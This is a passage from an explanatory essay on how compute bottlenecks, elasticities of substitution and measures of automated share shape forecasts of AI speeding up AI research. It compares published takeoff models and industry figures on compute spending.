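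In practice, k may already be large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, using frontier models. A laboratory with a hundredth of that memory and a research staff of 3,000 could run roughly 110 to 570 agents per person. If each agent did as much research as one employee, the model would allocate between 4 and 8 percent of the chips to agents. If each did a tenth as much, the share would rise to between 10 and 16 percent. In this model, competition for chips therefore has a real but fairly small effect, and most of the limit comes from the experiments.

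Hardware is also improving faster for running agents than for raw computation. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If experiments benefit only from raw capacity, each agent uses a smaller share of the computing stock every year. But some experiments resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, so an experiment on a new training method may spend most of its computation running a model. Such experiments also benefit from hardware that runs agents more efficiently.

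### How companies divide their computing power

AI companies use chips for experiments, final training runs of released models, and serving users. Recent filings for stock market listings have made this division easier to see.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final training runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on final training runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the computation used for each model these two companies had released, converted it into dollars using assumed chip prices and efficiency, and compared the results with the disclosed totals.

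| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final training runs, as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion, more than half of its compute | less than half | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | | 22.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion, about 60% | $2.7 billion, about 40% | |
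| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | |

MiniMax's figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on the estimated cost of one family of video models. Without that family, the share would be about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. They expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since these companies can copy what others have learned from experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

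Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between R&D and serving users. The latest figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and estimated that less than a third of it paid for serving customers.

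Inference Magazine had guessed a very different split of computing power, with 60 percent for customers, 30 percent for training the next model and 10 percent for experiments, though it called these numbers extremely rough. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, then about 5 percent of all its computing power went to final runs and about 45 percent to other research. A company that divides its computing power this way can't free many chips for experiments by giving up a final run.

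Some of that 45 percent was not spent on experiments in the narrow sense, since Denain and Wu's remainder also includes synthetic training data generation, basic research and models that the companies never released. The figure also measures spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because the chips sit idle between experiments, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

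Chips that serve users are the other possible source of computing power for research. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Moving the rest means turning away revenue that pays for future chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the world's capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that language models generate, grows by a factor of 3 to 4 a year while demand grows by a factor of about 10. The two rates are hard to compare directly, but if they are even roughly right, an experiment has to be worth more every year to justify using chips that could serve paying customers.

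### When the stock of chips grows

Assuming a fixed amount of computing power is useful over a few months but not over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about 1.2 million by then. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

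If experiment compute grows by a factor c, the fixed-compute ceiling becomes c·w^(−σ/(1−σ)). Quadrupling the number of chips therefore raises the ceiling from 5 to 20 when w is 0.2 and σ is 0.5. Part of that increase is not due to AI, because the extra chips would also have made human staff 1.18 times as fast. The ceiling relative to research without AI therefore rises to 17. With the laboratory's actual task speed-ups, AI makes research 3.0 times as fast on the old cluster and 4.8 times as fast on the larger one. More chips make AI labour more valuable because, without it, people would become the scarce input.

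Computing power therefore becomes a tighter bottleneck only while research labour grows faster than experiment compute. If both grew fourfold in a year, the balance would stay the same. In Forethought's scenario, research labour increases 900-fold. Experiment compute growing fourfold a year would take almost five years to catch up, and during that time chips would limit research much more than they do now.

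The number of experiments also grows more slowly than the number of chips if the experiments get larger. Forethought's interviewees gave examples of methods that work on large models but fail on small ones. A laboratory that must test such methods near the scale of its best models can run no more tests with four times the chips if each test needs four times the computation. One of the five interviewees expected diminishing returns once researchers had used up the easy improvements, unless computing power also kept growing.

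Companies can't speed up this growth at will. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for will start only between 2028 and 2031, and that its main suppliers also need chips for their own AI products. Companies can buy compute at short notice, but at a higher price. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on short-term compute, which cost it significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested a slower way round the limit, in which a company hires out its AI workers and spends the proceeds on chips. The company could then turn labour into computing power, but only as fast as factories can make chips and builders can finish data centres.

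The largest AI companies have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year while the world's grew 2.6 times a year, OpenAI would need all of it in about five years. Well before then, its growth would have to slow towards that of the chip industry, unless AI also sped up chip production.

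## Models that nest research tasks and computing power

The models so far use a single elasticity of substitution for all of a laboratory's inputs: ideas, code, analysis and chips. One number is unlikely to fit them all. Extra analysis can often make up for a shortage of code, but neither may help much once the computing cluster is fully used. Nested models instead use two functions, each with its own elasticity. An inner function combines the cognitive tasks into research labour, and an outer function combines that labour with experiment compute.

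### One function inside another

Take the invented laboratory again, but suppose that ordinary software already launched and watched the runs before AI, so people spend no time on that step. Before AI they spent 25 percent of their time choosing ideas, 50 percent coding and 25 percent analysing results. AI makes these tasks 2, 20 and 5 times faster, as before. The inner function is the formula for researcher uplift:

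U = [Σ s·g^(σ₁−1)]^(1/(σ₁−1))

Here σ₁ is the elasticity between cognitive tasks. At σ₁ = 0.5, the three terms in the sum are 0.25/√2, 0.5/√20 and 0.25/√5, which add up to 0.40. Raising that to the power −2 gives an uplift of about 6.2.

The outer function then combines this uplift with the chips:

speed = [(1−w)·U^((σ₂−1)/σ₂) + w·C^((σ₂−1)/σ₂)]^(σ₂/(σ₂−1))

C is experiment compute relative to its level before AI, w is its weight, and σ₂ is the elasticity between research labour and compute. When σ₂ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function U^(1−w)·C^w.

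Ryan Greenblatt has used exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights and an unchanged cluster, research speed is 2.7 times the baseline under Cobb-Douglas and 1.9 times at σ₂ = 0.5. In the second case, unlimited research labour would raise speed only to 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times the baseline, so the laboratory already has about 70 percent of the possible gain. A compute weight of 0.5, the minimum inferred from Anthropic's budget, would lower the two speeds to 2.5 and 1.7.

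The outer elasticity (σ₂) affects research speed much more here than the inner one (σ₁). Raising σ₁ from 0 to 1 increases researcher uplift from 5.0 to 8.0, but at σ₂ = 0.5 research speed only rises from 1.8 to 1.9. Raising σ₂ from 0 to 1, with uplift held at 6.2, increases research speed from 1.0 to 2.7.

At σ₂ = 0.5, 10 percent more chips would speed up research by 8 percent, while another doubling of coding speed would speed it up by less than 3 percent. Under Cobb-Douglas, the extra chips would speed it up by 4 percent and the faster coding by 10 percent.

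At σ₂ = 0.5, a larger cluster makes AI labour more valuable, as in the model with a single elasticity. Under Cobb-Douglas, AI multiplies research speed by 2.7 regardless of the number of chips.

### Where computing power enters

A modeller could instead treat running experiments as a fourth task, put the chips inside it, and combine all four tasks in one function. The elasticity between tasks then determines how easily compute substitutes for code and analysis, and σ₂ drops out of the model. With a weight of 0.45 for the experiment task and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, research speed is 1.9. A modeller who believes that labour and compute combine in Cobb-Douglas form, which gives a speed of 2.7, would therefore make a much more pessimistic assumption just by moving the chips.

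A modeller might also change the experiment task's weight to 0.2, because people in the original laboratory spent 20 percent of their time running experiments. This raises the calculated research speed from 1.9 to 3.0. But the 20 percent measured human work on the experiments, not the number of chips the experiments used.

Waiting time is no better as a measure. Two projects could each need 12 days of human work followed by an eight-day run, so that waiting takes 40 percent of the time in both, but one run might use 100 chips and the other only one. If a chip costs $2 an hour and staff cost $2,000 a day, computing power accounts for 62 percent of the first project's cost and less than 2 percent of the second's.

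The compute weight, w, should instead measure how much more research the laboratory would get from more chips. At the starting point, it is the percentage by which research output rises when experiment compute rises by one percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule, already applied to Anthropic's budget, that this percentage equals compute's share of research spending when a company minimises its costs. Waiting time has no such connection to the value of chips, because people wait for long runs even when chips are plentiful.

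Spending shares can mislead as well. Suppose doubling a company's researchers would raise its research output by half, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18 percent. The company should then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips. If it spends three or four times as much on chips as on researchers, either the guesses about output are badly wrong or the company isn't minimising its costs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in the second case its spending still reflects what it believes the two inputs are worth.

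The date of the budget matters for the same reason as the date of a time share. In the laboratory at σ₂ = 0.5, one percent more compute raised output by 0.45 percent before AI, and raises it by 0.84 percent now that labour is plentiful. If a company responds by buying more chips, its budget will partly reflect AI's effects so far, so its current spending share can't simply be used as w.

### Published models

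Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model in 2023 for the report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for the report, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs. Davidson used a CES function over tasks to model each of algorithm research, chip research, and the output of the whole economy. In the model, AI takes over more tasks as training compute grows and algorithms improve, and people move immediately to the tasks that remain. Tasks that need equipment, including experiments, can still hold research back.

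Davidson assumed weaker bottlenecks in research than in the wider economy. He reasoned that billions of copies of the smartest minds, each running a hundred times faster than a person, could greatly speed up research but couldn't speed up the delivery of goods and services nearly as much with existing technology. The comparison is plausible, but it gives little guidance on the actual elasticity in AI research.

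Epoch AI then built its own model, *GATE* (2025), of the economic effects of AI automation. It covers all labour tasks in the economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, which together increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for algorithm quality). Larger training runs let AI perform more kinds of task, and more inference compute adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already perform. The extra output pays for further investment. Users choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other, and whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the labour force.

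Because *GATE* covers the whole economy, it treats software research as an investment and doesn't break it into steps. It divides computing power between training and inference, with no separate share for experiments. It is therefore suited to studying whether AI will earn enough to pay for more chips, but is a poor guide to how much research a laboratory can do with the chips it has. It also leaves out the supply of data and assumes that automation creates no new tasks.

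The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, published a model much closer to the two-level formula. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier forecasts and put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point.

1. The share of coding tasks that AI can perform rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Human coders and AI then divide the tasks between them in the most productive way.
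2. An inner function combines the coding tasks with an elasticity of about 0.33. The model then takes the square root of the result, so four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much. This allows for the difficulty of dividing work among many coders.
3. An outer function combines coding labour with experiment compute, with an elasticity of about 0.87. Computing power has diminishing returns too, and ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many.
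4. The model multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7.

The forecasters usually state these elasticities as ρ, which equals (σ−1)/σ. The outer function's median ρ of −0.155 gives the elasticity of 0.87. This is close to Cobb-Douglas, but the ceiling, the rate of research progress with unlimited coding labour, is very uncertain. The model's 90 percent interval for it runs from 2 to 201.

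Research taste is outside both functions, so it works like the quality factor in Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier argument. In the invented laboratory at σ₂ = 0.5, doubling taste would raise research speed from 1.9 to 3.7, well above the ceiling of 2.2. Once AI can do all the coding, better taste therefore drives most of the further acceleration. With Eli Lifland's chosen parameters, there is a 38 percent chance that better taste alone keeps progress accelerating until it nears physical limits.

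The taste term is also the hardest part of the model to justify. People and AI systems acquire taste largely from experience with experiments, and some of that experience loses its value as models change. If taste improves only as fast as new experiments come in, computing power limits it too, and it shouldn't be entirely outside the outer function. The model also treats a laboratory's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, after AI has replaced those it can outperform. But if a few people with excellent judgement set the direction for everyone else, they may matter much more than their share of the average.

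Thomas Kwa tried to find out how much of this detail affects the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, whereas the AI Futures model has 33. Kwa dropped research taste and treated all AI research work as one set of tasks. The tasks can't replace one another at all, and those that AI performs never hold up the rest. If AI performs a share α of the tasks, people concentrate on the remainder, and research labour becomes H/(1−α), where H is the human staff. Research output is then

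(H/(1−α))^m·C^n

so the inner function is Amdahl's law and the outer one is Cobb-Douglas. Labour's share of the two exponents, m/(m+n), lies between 0.12 and 0.35.

These low labour shares limit the gain even without a ceiling. If the exponents add up to 1, an uplift of 6.2 makes research on a fixed cluster 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. So at this uplift, Kwa's assumptions give no more benefit than the nested example with σ₂ = 0.5. Even a hundredfold uplift would make research only 1.7 to 5 times as fast.

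Kwa's model still predicts that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research by 2032 in the median simulation, and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Much of this comes from the assumption that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. This growth is also why labour's share has little effect on the predicted date, since labour and computing power both increase quickly and either can drive progress. The date is much more sensitive to how fast new improvements become harder to find and how fast automation increases as AI gets better. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

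Lifland objected that with a Cobb-Douglas outer function, unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa replied that this isn't so implausible, and that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question anyway. With the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a tenfold rise in labour on a fixed cluster gives a research speed of 3.5 under Cobb-Douglas and 3.2 with the AI Futures elasticity. A hundredfold rise gives 12.6 and 8.4. Kwa is right that choosing between these two elasticities changes little for most of that range. But at σ₂ = 0.5 the hundredfold rise gives only 2.2, so the argument depends on the elasticity already being close to 1.

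| Model | What counts as a task | Where computing power enters | Elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Work in software research, chip research and the economy | Trains and runs AI; some tasks also need equipment | Below 1, with weaker bottlenecks in research |
| *GATE* | All labour in the economy | Trains AI and runs digital workers | The user chooses |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Coding | Outer function, beside coding labour | 0.33 inside, 0.87 outside |
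| Kwa's model for METR | All AI research work | Outer function, beside all research labour | 0 inside, 1 outside |

Models differ in what they count as "compute". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the inference compute that runs automated researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment compute the only input to research, equivalent to a compute weight of 1. More AI labour can't speed up research in that model, so the model can't be used to estimate how much automation would help.

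### When the number of chips stays constant

A nested function gives research speed at one moment. Better algorithms then make AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which speeds up the search for the next improvement. Economists usually describe the process with an equation of the form

dA/dt ∝ A^φ·F^λ

where A is the level of the algorithms and F is research effort, the result of the outer function. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones, and it is lower when good ideas are harder to find.

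Constant-compute models hold the number of chips fixed to test whether this loop can sustain itself through software improvements alone. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cognitive labour grows in proportion to the level of software while experiment compute stays the same. One of the model's main inputs is the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, which could be calculated with a nested function.

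Progress keeps accelerating if a one percent rise in A increases dA/dt by more than one percent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for this, assuming AI labour grows in proportion to A. If σ₂ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits F, so lasting acceleration requires φ > 1. They consider φ > 1 fairly implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant human staff. The condition is φ + (1−w)λ > 1 under Cobb-Douglas and φ + λ > 1 if σ₂ is above 1.

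The first condition may be avoidable if better algorithms also let the laboratory run experiments with less computation, because the same chips can then run more experiments every year. Research effort can then grow in proportion to A whatever the value of σ₂, even if the inputs are strong complements, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1.

Progress can speed up or slow down depending on how much compute each experiment needs. Suppose algorithms become ten times better, with invented values of φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, and a compute weight of 0.45. If each experiment still needs as much compute as before, the growth rate of A falls to 0.77 times its original value under Cobb-Douglas and to 0.51 times at σ₂ = 0.5. If each needs a tenth as much, the growth rate rises to 1.6 times its original value.

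Whitfill and Wu doubt, with good reason, that better algorithms would ease the limit that computing power places on research. Algorithms that make experiments more efficient also make the main training run more efficient. If the company uses that gain to train a more advanced model, and experiments must grow with the model to stay useful, the same cluster can run no more of them than before. Better algorithms ease the limit only if smaller experiments remain informative.

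Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase per point has so far been around 9 percent, though it appears to be rising. Both figures depend on uncertain data, including engineers' reports of their own productivity.

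Progress can speed up a lot even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating it. *Speed-up calculator* assumes that training and inference compute keep growing after automation, so the supply of AI researchers grows with them, much faster than human staff did. Labour's share of software research determines how much this helps. A feedback loop this weak then multiplies the gain by a constant factor. Under Davidson's quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and, if software accounts for half of all AI progress, total progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. Because these estimates assume growing compute, they don't apply to a fixed cluster.

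### Two estimates of the outer elasticity

The outer elasticity strongly affects all these results, particularly the ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives labour and compute equal weights, which puts the ceiling at 32 if the elasticity is 0.83 but only 5.7 if it is 0.71, the value that corresponds to Epoch AI's suggested ρ of −0.4. Few people could tell those two elasticities apart by introspection, so data would be valuable.

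Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest combination of researchers and chips for a given amount of research. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company should use more of it per researcher, and by more if one can easily replace the other. In symbols,

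ln(K/H) = constant + σ₂·ln(wage/price of compute)

where K is research compute and H is the number of staff. If the elasticity is 0.5, a doubling of the wage relative to the price of compute raises compute per person by about 40 percent. If it is 2, compute per person quadruples.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and raw computing power was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A second estimate replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

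Both estimates come from the same 27 observations. Computation became much cheaper, wages rose, and companies used far more computing power per employee. If the unit of computing power is a fixed amount of computation, companies appear to have replaced expensive people with cheap chips. If the unit is an experiment near the frontier, its price rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew faster than computation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

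The choice between the two depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a company can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of its largest models, it can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. This doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimate as long as the ratio of experiment size to model size stays fixed, but AI that became better at extrapolating would in effect give the company more chips.

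The available data are not enough to resolve the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute over the period. They took a ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not distort the estimates, because the constant in the equation absorbs it, but a change in the ratio over time would. They acknowledge that assuming a fixed ratio is an especially serious problem for the frontier-experiment estimate, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

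They offer one argument for preferring that estimate. If raw computing power were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have left the elasticity unchanged, but it changed. This test is weakened by their measure of research compute, which is a third of training compute, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation and makes the two move together. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

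Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The next table shows what the managers should answer about extra labour on a fixed cluster, with a compute weight of 0.45.

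| Outer elasticity | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.87 | 1.45 | 3.2 | 8.4 | about 170 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 3.5 | 12.6 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.52 | 5.1 | 41 | no limit |

An elasticity of zero would be easy to detect, because a manager would say that doubling the staff achieves nothing. The other elasticities imply such similar answers for twice the labour that managers' guesses would be too imprecise to distinguish a ceiling of 2.2 from no ceiling. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the elasticities better, but few managers have seen their research staff grow tenfold while the cluster stayed the same.

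## What it means for a share of AI research to be automated

Kwa's model represents what AI can do with one number, the automated share (α). Research labour in the model is H/(1−α), so it grows tenfold when α rises from 90 to 99 percent. But a laboratory that says AI does 90 percent of its research could be counting kinds of task, working hours, lines of code or money, and these measures can give very different figures.

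### Five ways to count

Suppose a research team without AI does ten kinds of task in 100 hours a week. Nine of these tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs, watching training runs and drawing graphs, take 60 hours in total. The tenth, deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, takes the other 40. AI then takes over the nine, and people spend 10 hours a week reviewing its work. The senior staff who make the decisions earn three times as much per hour as the staff who did everything else.

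| What the share counts | Calculation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Human time before AI | 60 of 100 hours | 60% |
| Present human time | 10 of 50 hours | 20% |
| Lines of code | AI writes all of them | 100% |
| Value, measured by pay before AI | 60 of 180 units of pay | 33% |

In task models, α is the fraction of research tasks that AI can perform, with each task weighted by the human time it needs without AI. For this team, α is 60 percent. The weights are the time shares (s) in the formulas for research speed.

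The number of kinds of task depends on how someone divides the work. Someone who split the deciding into five kinds would get 9 out of 14, or 64 percent, instead of 90 percent. Oddly, the figure based on present human time falls as AI improves. If the team no longer needed to review AI's work, people would spend no time on the nine tasks and the share would drop from 20 percent to zero.

AI can write every line of code while people still make all the decisions. Anthropic calls lines of code a poor proxy for output, Tom's Hardware reported. Pay is a better guide to value, because a company that hires sensibly pays roughly what one more hour of each kind of work is worth. But pay doesn't show how much the company would lose without that work. If either coding or decision-making stopped, the team would produce almost nothing, so by that measure each is worth nearly the whole output.

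The definition of α also concerns what AI can do, whether or not people use it. Anthropic's research on labour market impacts measures something closer to use, counting a task only if a language model could in theory help with it and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. A share measured this way can rise just because more people adopt a tool, even if the tool hasn't improved.

### Assistance, review and full automation

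With assistance, a person does the task and AI makes it faster. With human review, AI does the task and a person checks the result. With full automation, nobody spends any time on the task. The table counted the nine reviewed tasks as automated, but Kwa's formula assumes that people spend no time on automated tasks. Putting 60 percent into the formula gives the team 2.5 times as much research labour. But the week's work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50, so the team gets only twice as much done.

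Review also limits later gains. As long as the nine tasks still take 10 of the original 60 hours of human work, they can't go more than six times as fast per hour of that work, however fast AI becomes. Until the review stops, giving these tasks a finite speed-up (g) is more accurate than including them in α.

Some measures instead count assisted tasks as partly automated. Anthropic's labour market research gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to assistance, then averages across tasks, weighted by the time people spend on them. If the reviewed tasks counted as assistance, the team's share would be 30 percent. This may be a reasonable way to compare occupations, but putting 30 percent into Kwa's formula gives only 1.4 times as much labour, which is too low.

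Reviewing AI output can take a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. People can check a sample instead, or let another AI system do a first check. The boundary between review and full automation then depends on how much unchecked work a company will accept.

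A person and an AI can also share a single task. When Anthropic studied sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This could count as assistance because a person directs the work, or as automation because AI carries it out.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was contributing autonomously. According to Globaia's summary, AI was speeding up progress mainly by helping researchers, and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. So even where AI had made that work much faster, little of it counted as automated in the strict sense.

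### Lists of research tasks

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and which parts AI might take over. Their tasks fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs seemed easier to automate. High-level planning and analysing results seemed harder, because they require deep reasoning about new situations. The participants disagreed or were unsure about detailed planning, making systems more efficient, and organising training across many chips.

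All eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description, which might automate half or more of their own work. One of the more pessimistic interviewees considered a 20 to 50 percent gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. By late 2026, agents were already doing both tasks, well before the optimists' five years had passed. People still set the research priorities, which fits what the interviewees said about high-level planning.

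One interviewee warned that the effect of automation could be much larger or smaller than one would expect from the number of hours automated. High-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Even a correct α can therefore leave out much of automation's effect on productivity.

Epoch AI drew up a more detailed list. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, modelled it on O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. O\*NET's own descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

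Epoch AI's list groups more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, has separate tasks for monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It called the ratings quite subjective and based the list on published work and brainstorming, so it invited AI researchers to correct both.

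The average of these ratings doesn't measure the share of research that is automated. Sixty tasks all rated 4 would average 80 percent of the maximum, but if only a 5 means full automation, AI wouldn't be doing any of them alone. Calculating α also requires knowing how many hours each task takes.

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 categories of task for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. They weighted each category by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Karthik Tadepalli describes this method in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Favaro and Wright published only aggregate shares, without the list of tasks or the separate ratings.

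Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). AI leads, as opposed to collaborating with people, when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). A person may still check the results, so the share that needs no human time could be smaller than 26 percent.

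Other measures give much higher figures for the same company, but they don't contradict the 26 percent because they count different things. Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, which would put AI's share of all working hours at 86 percent. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's, and these hours cover the whole company, including sales and contracts.

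Favaro and Wright may also be counting current staff hours rather than hours from before AI. Suppose people now spend a fifth as long as they used to on the tasks that Claude leads, and the mix of work hasn't changed. Those tasks would originally have taken 64 percent of staff time. Outsiders can't make this correction from the published figures. The independent evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in might be able to, since they are supposed to get access to internal data.

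### From time horizon to automated share

Tadepalli found a way to estimate how quickly the automated share, α, grows. It uses an AI's time horizon instead of a list of tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR measures time horizons on a set of software and research tasks. If AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, α is the fraction of research hours that people would spend on tasks no longer than the horizon.

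To calculate that fraction, one has to know how research hours are spread over short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that beyond some length h₀ they follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls as a fixed power of T:

share of hours in tasks longer than T = B·(T/h₀)^(−k)

Here B is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀, and a higher index k means that long tasks take up less of the work. People must do everything beyond AI's horizon h, so putting h in place of T gives the human-only share:

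1 − α = B·(h/h₀)^(−k)

Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimated k at 1.31 from the times that skilled professionals took to complete 96 of METR's tasks. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.

The next table shows the human-only share for Tadepalli's main estimate of k and for both ends of the range considered plausible. It assumes that half of a laboratory's research hours go to tasks longer than eight hours.

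| Time horizon | k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 20% | 14% |
| 32 hours | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| 64 hours | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 128 hours | 12% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent requires a horizon 5.8 times as long if k is 1.31, but 84 times as long if k is 0.52. METR found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the increase would take about 11 months with the higher k and 2.3 years with the lower. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would take as long again, and the share would never quite reach 100 percent.

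The horizon grows partly because training runs get larger, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips should expect slower automation. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software. With k at 1.31, a year of growth at the recent rate cuts the human-only share to 8 percent of its starting value, while a year of software progress alone cuts it to 31 percent.

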